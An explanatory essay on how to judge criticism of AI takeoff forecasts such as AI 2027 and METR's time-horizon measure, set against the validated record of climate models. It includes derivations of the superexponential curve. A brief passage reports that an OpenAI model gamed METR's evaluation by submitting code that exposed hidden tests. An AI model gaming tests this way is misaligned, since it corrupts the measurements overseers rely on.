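# Criticism of AI takeoff models and contrarian attacks on climate models: telling scrutiny from manufactured doubt

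## What AI takeoff models and climate models are, and how each has been tested

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. AI takeoff models forecast how fast AI will improve after that, once it does much of the research that improves it. Both kinds reached a wide public in April 2025, when a small group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group also published the calculations behind the story. Climate models, which are much older, are computer simulations of atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Governments have relied on their projections for decades when deciding how fast to cut emissions.

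Critics of AI takeoff models and critics of climate models can sound alike. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, worked through part of the *AI 2027* calculations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He concluded that the model's structure was highly questionable and that its authors had done very little to check it against data. Someone is likely to answer that climate deniers also say climate models rest on too many assumptions and are too uncertain to guide policy. That answer can be a fair warning or an excuse not to read the critique. To tell which, a reader first needs to know what each kind of model consists of and how its results compared with what happened.

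### The terms

A timeline model estimates when a milestone in AI will be reached, such as "an even chance by 2029", while a takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, a year's worth of progress takes six months, and the resulting better AI may shorten the next year's worth further.

Most of the argument over dates depends on one measure, the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*,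 a thread on the forum LessWrong. These horizons do not measure how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete.

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated it at about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up since 2024. At seven months per doubling, a horizon of one hour grows to a little over three hours in a year. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, for instance seven months, then six, then five.

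The central number in climate models is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed doubled, for example from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to 560. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

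Manufactured doubt is criticism that someone produces or promotes to delay action rather than to improve knowledge. The standard example is the tobacco industry's long effort to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled. A climate contrarian is a critic who disputes or plays down the mainstream findings on human-caused warming, though many people given that label reject it. A contrarian can be sincere, so contrarian criticism isn't always manufactured doubt.

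### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when an AI system they call a superhuman coder would arrive. By their definition, the leading AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish the coding work of AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which research to do.

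Their first method extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They chose a shorter doubling time than the trend's seven months because growth since 2024 had looked faster, though they note that few data points support this. Each author then picks the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic picks one and a half months of working time, while Lifland picks ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering.

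Anyone can do a crude version of the calculation by hand. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work (about 250 hours) is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 45 months, which puts the superhuman coder at the end of 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which is how the model represents superexponential growth, the ten doublings take about 29 months and the date becomes August 2027. Lifland's threshold requires about sixteen doublings, or six years at a constant pace. Lifland gave a 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to shrinking ones and 10% to lengthening ones. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

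The program then adds around four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, adjusts for the better systems that companies keep in-house, and shortens the whole timeline on the assumption that improving AI speeds up research along the way. It repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from the authors' ranges, and the spread of results is the forecast. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project responds with good humour to the criticism that it relies on straight lines, and argues that a straight line is a great place to start a forecast.

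The second method, which the authors preferred, begins with RE-Bench, a METR set of research-engineering tasks. The authors estimate when AI will reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level they expect of the best humans. They then estimate how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, separate that point from a superhuman coder. The distance consists of gaps: longer tasks, bigger codebases, work without ready-made tests to check against, several projects at once, skills specific to frontier AI development, lower cost with higher speed, and an allowance for whatever they forgot. Lifland's middle estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months. Those of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch add up to about 75. (For skewed distributions like these the sum of the medians is a little lower than the median of the sum, so both totals run short.)

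| Arrival of the superhuman coder: median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Time-horizon method, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Gaps method, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Gaps method, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
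| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

These intervals are very wide, which the year in the scenario's title does not convey. Neither lead author had 2027 as an overall median. After feedback from readers, Lifland moved his median on the first method by two years within a month of publication. In December 2025 the authors attached a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and on December 31 they announced a rebuilt model to replace it.

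### What climate models rest on, and how they did

A climate model divides air and sea into boxes and steps them forward in time under laws that nobody derived from the temperature record: conservation of energy, mass and momentum, and the absorption of heat radiation by gases, which laboratories can measure. For carbon dioxide there is a standard approximation. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the extra heating in watts per square metre is

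ΔF ≈ 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

so that a doubling adds 5.35 × 0.69, or about 3.7 watts. If nothing else changed, the surface would have to warm by a bit over 1°C before the planet radiated that much more heat to space. The rest of the 3°C comes from feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and water. Clouds change too, and they are the hard part, because they are far smaller than the boxes. Modellers stand in for them with approximations that they adjust by hand, and disagreement over clouds is the main reason why models differ in their climate sensitivity. A critic has every right to go after those approximations. The radiation physics would still be there afterwards.

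Physics of this quality doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared observed warming with 17 projections of global average temperature that modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. This is a harder test than a backcast (climate scientists say "hindcast"), in which modellers run a model over past years whose temperatures they already know. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming.

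A projection can be wrong because the model's physics is off or because the modeller misjudged how much carbon dioxide, methane and other gases people would emit. Only the first is a fault in the climate model. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of warming per unit of extra heating, which removes the effect of the emissions guess. On that comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case of a wrong emissions guess is James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, which projected warming that was too fast, largely because it assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than people went on to release.

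The study tested only seventeen forecasts, and only for the global average temperature. It doesn't show that models can predict rainfall in a particular valley, and some of the newest models project more warming than the observations support. Still, the forecasts were made in advance, some of them decades ahead, and most of them held up.

### How good METR's yardstick is

AI timeline models have no counterpart to the radiation laws used in climate models, and their measure of AI ability is much worse than a thermometer's measure of temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI ability, meaning one on which each unit is the same increase everywhere, as a degree Celsius is. The time a task takes a human is a clever substitute because it at least has a unit that everyone understands, but it doesn't show whether the step from one-hour to two-hour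 tasks is comparable to the step from one-month to two-month tasks.

METR's procedure runs as follows. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and for the rest it falls back on estimates. It lets each AI attempt each task several times, marks every attempt pass or fail, and fits a curve. In the notation of METR (2026), slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task of human length t is

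p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows as h × (1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which is a gentle slope: on tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon the curve still gives GPT-5 about one chance in eight.

The early fits relied on very little data. titotal counted 11 data points in the series behind the *AI 2027* forecast, and showed that two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could fit them about equally well but give very different values for 2030. There are also few tasks. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* notes that only 14 samples fall in the range from one to four hours, which is where the best systems of 2025 were. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had first measured. Most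 of the new values fell inside the old error bars, which is somewhat reassuring.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. A penalty had made every curve shallower than the data warranted, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's note on the correction also describes many other weak points, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer with a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers that figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Human task times are also noisy, with four in five individual attempts falling within a factor of about three of the true length. Altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this is strictly better performance, because the curve could now drop more steeply. The note still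 ranks the choice of tasks as a larger source of error than any of these, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

An error in the level of the measured horizon affects a forecast less than it seems to. When the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a figure that is 20% too high shifts the forecast date by about five weeks, and a figure that is double the true value shifts it by 4.5 months. But the uncertainty at the top of the range is larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or about seventeen months of forecast. He also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An error in the slope matters more than one in the level because it grows with every year of extrapolation. Ten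 doublings take under three years at 3.5 months each, the apparent pace since 2024, and nearly six years at the seven-month pace of the whole series.

Since then the best systems have exceeded what METR's tasks can reliably measure. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For instance, it packed code into its trial submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such runs, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

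METR has been open about most of this. In January 2026 one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR partly concedes the point about tasks. Its follow-up work found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Witkin's conclusion still looks too strong. The tasks may be tidy, but systems went from failing nearly all the long ones to passing many of them, which measurement noise alone doesn't explain.

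In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Coding ability, where a computer can check the answer, kept rising exponentially.

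### How the AI forecasts turned out

The easiest test of a timeline model is a backcast, which checks the model against past data. AI Futures Project did not run one before publishing *AI 2027*. titotal later did and found a poor fit. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes this largely to a bug. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fits past horizons much better and the exponential version fits them worse. AI Futures Project says the good fit was luck. It also doubts how much a backcast can prove here, since the past data are a single noisy trend combined from three sets of tasks. That doubt is reasonable, and it also shows how little data there is to test the model against.

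AI takeoff forecasts can now be checked against events, though only over a short period. In August 2025 Aaron Staley, a commenter in tdo's thread, pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published, so roughly half of the predicted gain had occurred. After 2025 ended, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which means a forecast year takes about eighteen months. It later raised the 65% figure. The project was grading itself, but it reported that its forecast had missed, which is some reason to trust the result.

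People who expected less progress have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which surveys specialists and practised forecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more direct estimate of what takeoff models forecast. It drew on the company's internal data, which outsiders almost never get. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on well-defined tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimates that four-fifths of the acceleration came from the use of AI. In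 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi interprets this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The article adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders cannot check that result, though, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Hausfather and colleagues used published projections and public temperature records, so anyone can redo their calculations.

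Evidence from everyday work at the companies is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of its research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore had an even chance of success on real OpenAI tasks of roughly two or three hours, whereas in February Opus 4.6 had an even chance on METR's tidier tasks of about 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that both the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a strong case about the level of ability, but the pace of progress is harder to judge, because a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow by most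 standards. His claim of slow growth concerns only the stricter 80% threshold between June and October.

### Where this leaves a critic

Anyone who claims that climate models cannot predict warming has to explain how 14 of 17 old projections got the response to greenhouse gases about right. Saying that the models are uncertain doesn't explain it. In the 1970s, before the models had a track record, a critic making the same claim would still have had to find something wrong with the physics.

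A critic of an AI takeoff model mostly faces neither obstacle. titotal argues that a model should have strong conceptual grounds or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that the *AI 2027* timelines model had neither. The model's developers dispute most of his particular criticisms, but they respond to this one by saying that the future of AI is less well understood than the things physicists model, and that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That may well be right, and it is a reason to build such models, but the response includes no test record that the critic has overlooked.

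The AI Futures Project could build a better record fairly quickly if it copied the second comparison in the climate study. Its forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, no catastrophe and no serious disruption to the chip supply. Someone grading it later could enter the computing power and investment that companies actually had, then check whether the rest of the model gives the right horizons. The April 2025 version was replaced after about nine months, but it can still be tested, just as Hausfather and colleagues tested climate models that their makers had long since abandoned.

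The short record is also a problem for confident doubters. The lack of validation for a forecast of 2027 does not make 2050 a better forecast, and benchmark scores have already exceeded the predictions of the experts who expected slow progress.

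## Checking an objection to the shape of a growth curve

AI forecasts have such a short track record that most objections to them concern their assumptions, and a reader can check some of these objections with a calculator. One example is titotal's objection to the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model. He argues that the curve behaves strangely, and that neither the data nor the authors' reasons justify the 40 to 45% probability they gave it.

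### From a sentence to a formula

Lifland and Jurkovic described the curve in one sentence: each successive doubling takes 10% less time. They printed no equation, so titotal derived one. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on, and the first n of them together take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

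After n doublings the horizon is 2ⁿ times its starting value H₀. Solving the equation for n and substituting gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative because 1 − a is less than one. As t approaches T₀/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon grows to infinity.

The model's central values are H₀ = 15 minutes, T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1. Successive doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 3.75 years, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. It passes Jurkovic's 250-hour threshold after about 2.4 years, compared with 3.7 years on a plain exponential. These figures leave out the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the full program adds to every curve.

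Past the 45 months, the formula gives nonsense. When titotal tried 2030, he got a complex number. He doesn't think this rules the curve out, since a curve can be a decent approximation for a while, and the program stops using this one once the horizon reaches the required threshold. The commentator Zvi goes further in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, and thinks nonsense is an acceptable output for a model that has hit a singularity.

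But the curve is already odd before it breaks. At Lifland's threshold of ten working years, each doubling takes about three and a half weeks, even without any contribution from AI to the research. Companies usually need months to train a new flagship model. Anyone who uses the curve that far out should be able to explain what would improve so quickly.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The expression T₀/a includes neither the present horizon nor the required one. titotal reports that a Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested this by setting the starting horizon in the authors' program to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the program's runs use other curves.

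Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes raises the number of doublings needed to reach 250 hours from ten to about 46. By the formula, the 36 extra doublings delay the arrival from 2.4 years to 3.7 in the superexponential runs, compared with a delay from 3.7 years to 17 on a plain exponential.

The objection is fair, even though nobody thinks that AI has a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The reason to build a forecast on METR's data is that METR measures the horizon. If the model gives nearly the same date whatever that measurement is, then the date comes from T₀ and a, and a was chosen without any measurement. The problem also shows up with realistic numbers. Suppose METR's tidy tasks make AI look more capable than it is, and the true horizon in March 2025 was a quarter of the published one. That correction delays the forecast by nine months on a plain exponential but by only three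 on the published superexponential.

AI Futures Project replies that the test changes one input and wrongly leaves another alone. Its authors think that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and not on the calendar. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the curve, where doublings are slower, so anyone who lowers H₀ should lengthen T₀ too. On a graph this slides the whole curve to the right. The project didn't publish figures for the 15-nanosecond case, but they follow from the formula:

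| Starting horizon | Curve | Years until 250 hours | Years until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Exponential | 3.7 | never |
| 15 minutes | Superexponential | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Exponential | 17 | never |
| 15 nanoseconds | Superexponential, only H₀ changed | 3.7 | 3.75 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Superexponential, shifted as the authors recommend | 162 | 163 |

The first doubling alone takes 16 years on the shifted curve. In the realistic case, where the true horizon is a quarter of the published one, the correction adds about ten and a half months on the shifted curve, slightly more than on the exponential.

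The mathematics of the reply is right, and it shows that a superexponential forecast can respond sensibly to a lower starting point. But the April 2025 program was still flawed, because it offered H₀ and T₀ as separate settings without a warning that they should be set together. Lifland partly conceded this in the notes to his May 2025 update, writing that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. Zvi, who defends most of the model, agrees that the test exposed a fault. He would delay the superexponential effects until the horizon is at least a few minutes long.

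### A guess without error bars

The program drew most of its inputs at random from the authors' ranges, but it held a fixed at 10%. titotal calls that choice "seemingly arbitrary" and a one of the most influential numbers in the model. The caption of a graph in the *AI 2027* scenario even gave a different value, 15%. How much a matters depends on how far the curve has to run, as the formula shows with the other inputs at their central values:

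| Reduction per doubling (a) | Years until 250 hours (Jurkovic) | Years until ten working years (Lifland) | Years until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 3.7 | 6.1 | never |
| 5% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.75 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

With Jurkovic's threshold, raising the reduction from 5% to 15% brings the date forward by a year. With Lifland's, the same change brings it forward by almost two years, and going from no reduction to 15% brings it forward by nearly four. So titotal is right that *a* is important, though this is clearer for Lifland's forecast than for Jurkovic's.

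Lifland added uncertainty about *a* in his May 2025 update, and the median moved by only one month. This small shift doesn't show that the omission was harmless, because a range that extends to both sides of the old value mostly widens a forecast rather than moving its median. As Zvi points out, the authors had also already covered some of the uncertainty by dividing their runs between three kinds of curve.

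The same update made a larger change to the curve's shape, letting growth begin as an exponential and turn superexponential at some longer horizon. About a quarter of the runs were superexponential from the start, and roughly 90% eventually became so. This moved the median of the time-horizon method back by five months. Lifland's reason was that doublings are more likely to get easier when tasks are long. titotal found the change bizarre, and one of his objections is hard to answer. If growth is still exponential today, the faster progress since 2024 can't be evidence for the superexponential curve, although the authors had listed it as such in April.

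Another of the April arguments was that companies used to hold finished models back for months but more recently released them almost at once, and that correcting for this would make the trend more superexponential. titotal showed that the correction makes recent growth slower. If one model waited seven months for release and a later one waited one month, the real gap between them was six months longer than the gap between their release dates. Lifland agreed to delete the argument, and it has since been removed. Zvi agrees with titotal here too.

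### Two fits and six curves

Even if growth is superexponential, it needn't follow this curve. titotal fitted this curve's formula to METR's 11 data points and got H₀ = 9.5 minutes, T₀ = 4.6 months and a = 8.4%. He then fitted his own curve, "quadexp", with the same H₀. On quadexp, the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t². A doubling takes five and a half months at the start and a little under four by 2030, so growth keeps speeding up, but the horizon stays finite at every date.

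The two curves fit the past about equally well, but by 2030 the authors' formula gives an infinite horizon, while quadexp gives a horizon of a few months. METR's own researchers had chosen not to fit anything more complex than a plain exponential.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about why some of the data deserve more attention than the rest. He endorses none of them. The table gives the dates at which the curves reach the two authors' thresholds.

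| Curve | Story behind it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast pace of 2024–25 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
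| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

When he drew these curves in June 2025, their forecasts ranged from less than a year to never. The hyperexponential and the *AI 2027* superexponential have since proved too fast. On both curves, AI would succeed at 80% of 250-hour tasks by mid-2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not finish most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. Those tasks are messier than METR's, but that hardly explains a gap this large. These two curves had especially fast settings, so their error doesn't count against every superexponential curve.

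AI Futures Project agrees with the six-curve argument, so both sides accept that the past data can't show which curve is right. titotal concludes that people shouldn't base plans on any one curve. The project concludes that a forecaster has to choose on other grounds, and its own are conceptual. In its full reply, it says it should have given the superexponential curve more than the original 45%.

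### Infinite horizons by definition

One of the arguments comes from the METR paper that introduced time horizons, which AI Futures Project quotes. Suppose an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do. Its success rate then stays at or above 80% however long the task is, so its 80% time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve can't reach infinity by a finite date, so if somebody builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

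The April 2025 paper mentioned this argument but didn't endorse it. titotal rejects it, arguing that an infinite horizon would mean a task that a human could finish only in infinite time. This misreads the definition. The horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate drops below a cut-off, so an infinite horizon means that the rate stays above the cut-off at every length. The horizon is also defined relative to people, so any problems that defeat every AI don't limit it unless humans can solve them.

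AI Futures Project adds two conditions that METR doesn't impose. The AI must finish as quickly as a typical human engineer at the company who does such work, and it may use only a proportionate share of the company's computing power. Longer tasks therefore allow more time and computing power. The AI's success rate might then rise with task length, or fall and level off somewhere above 80%, and in either case the 80% horizon is infinite. The rate might also fall below 80% at some enormous length, making the horizon finite. AI Futures Project considers this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

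Lifland supports this with a thought experiment in which a human coder, sped up a hundred times, could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This calculation applies only if the attempts are independent and the coder can tell which one succeeded. The coder can use automatic tests to check this in well-defined software tasks, but recognising a good result is often most of the work in open-ended research.

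The definition is sound, but it falls well short of supporting the forecast. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is 80,000 working hours. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes about 18 doublings, which a plain exponential covers in seven years at 4.5 months per doubling. An AI with that horizon would be extraordinary, and getting there wouldn't require the horizon to become infinite.

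The definition also doesn't determine when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything, then accelerate sharply. AI Futures Project admits that this is conceivable. Its best guess is that the bend will appear earlier and the change will be less abrupt. That may well be true, but the definition doesn't imply it. A forecast for 2027 or 2030 depends on when the bend starts.

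There is also a mismatch with METR's procedure, which fits each AI's results with a curve that always falls to zero for long enough tasks. It therefore gives a finite horizon to any AI whose success declines with task length at all. As AIs approach an infinite horizon, their success should decline more gradually with task length, and the ratio of their 50% horizon to their 80% horizon should grow. Lifland and Jurkovic put that ratio at about five in METR's original report. For GPT-5, five months later, it was about five and a half. The fits are too noisy for this difference to indicate a change.

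### Whether long tasks share skills

The other argument is about what makes long tasks hard. Lifland, who wrote this part of the reply by AI Futures Project, compares going from one-minute to two-minute tasks with going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks. Short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge of many different kinds. Long projects depend on a smaller set of skills, such as making and revising plans, dividing up the work, and noticing and fixing mistakes. A worker uses these skills repeatedly within a project and again in the next one. An AI that gets better at them also gets better at nearly every kind of long task, so later doublings should need less progress than early ones.

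Setting a = 0.1 implies that the step from one month to two takes roughly 60% as long as the step from one day to two, because about five doublings separate them. (titotal writes that it would be 60% easier, but the correct figure is 40%, a small slip in his favour.) He doubts that this holds for people and doubts it more for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for short jobs are common, but examples of year-long projects are scarce. He suggests that an amateur can get through a week-long job by copying code, but that a year-long job takes someone with years of experience.

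Zvi replies that this applies only to the early stage of learning the basic components. In his view, someone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. People stop mainly because they age and their priorities change, and software doesn't have those problems. A reader of *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* worries instead that tasks of 12 or 48 hours may require internal representations that the systems of the time lacked entirely. Progress could then stall at such a point, however smooth the earlier trend.

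*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk, treats a long task as a chain of steps whose difficulties add up. In the simplest version, an AI makes a fatal error at a constant rate, say once per hundred hours of work, which gives it a 50% horizon of 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the rate halves every few months, the horizon grows exponentially. For superexponential growth, the error rate must fall faster than exponentially, and for an infinite horizon, it must reach zero.

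That could happen if AI learned to recover from its mistakes, since an error that the AI later repairs isn't fatal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already reached this stage on software tasks that are easy to check. The AI can keep testing and repairing its work, so beyond some task length each doubling comes more easily than the last. The article limits this claim to such tasks, and says that on many others AI systems have somewhat poor judgement and trouble recognising their own mistakes. Recovery is a better reason to expect superexponential growth than the similarity between long tasks, because it gives a mechanism and the conditions under which it works. Those conditions are a problem for the forecast, because a superhuman coder has to do all of an AI company's coding, including the parts that no automatic test covers.

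Lifland also tried to estimate the size of the effect from his own coding experience, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 30%. By his estimates, the published curve speeds up too much early on and too little later. He looked for a better formula that was about as simple, found none, and kept the old one. To his credit, he published this. The estimates are still one person's impressions, and nobody has done the year-long tasks under METR's conditions.

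My reading aside, the balance can be put in numbers.

### The curve in the December 2025 model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces the rebuilt model, which keeps the superexponential curve and makes it the default. Users can switch to an exponential curve or to one on which doublings get harder. Each doubling is d times as hard as the one before, where d = 1 − a. The old value of d was 0.9, and Lifland's median is now 0.92, with a range around it.

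In both models, the curve depends on progress rather than calendar time. The April 2025 program measured progress in months at the pace of 2024. The new model measures it in effective compute, the amount of training computation that an AI of a given ability would need with the methods of a fixed reference year. More chips and better algorithms both raise effective compute. The horizon becomes infinite after a certain amount of it, so the date comes later if investment or chip production slows. The new model projects slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff than the April program did, which delays the superhuman coder by about a year.

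Small revisions still have large effects. With d = 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the first doubling time, up from ten times. In December 2025, AI Futures Project also raised its estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. If effective compute grows steadily and AI doesn't help with the research, the new d and a 5.5-month doubling time give an infinite horizon in 5.7 years, compared with 3.75 years under the April values.

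Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, reports in AI Futures Project's post that removing the superexponential while keeping his other settings delays the date at which AI can replace a company's whole coding staff by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moves up to 2030. In the April 2025 model with central values, the choice of curve changed the date by only 20 months, between January 2027 and September 2028. The comparison is rough because the milestones and settings differ, but curve shape remains one of the largest assumptions in the forecast.

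AI Futures Project has since reduced its dependence on superexponential growth. In an August 2026 update, it added other ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated, including one based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The project expects some superexponential growth there too, but says that it matters far less. The three methods gave quite similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is useful, though all three methods are part of one model and share its other assumptions.

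### What later measurements can settle

METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole series. This is strong evidence against a forecast that simply extends the old pace, but weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because both a new, faster exponential that began in 2024 and a section of a superexponential fit the data.

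In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards explaining the speed-up as a temporary boost, although he prefers the superexponential on theoretical grounds. He notes in AI Futures Project's post that other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, and the theory doesn't predict superexponential growth for those. Companies had also begun in 2024 to expand reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it uses most of their training computation, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of the climb to infinity.

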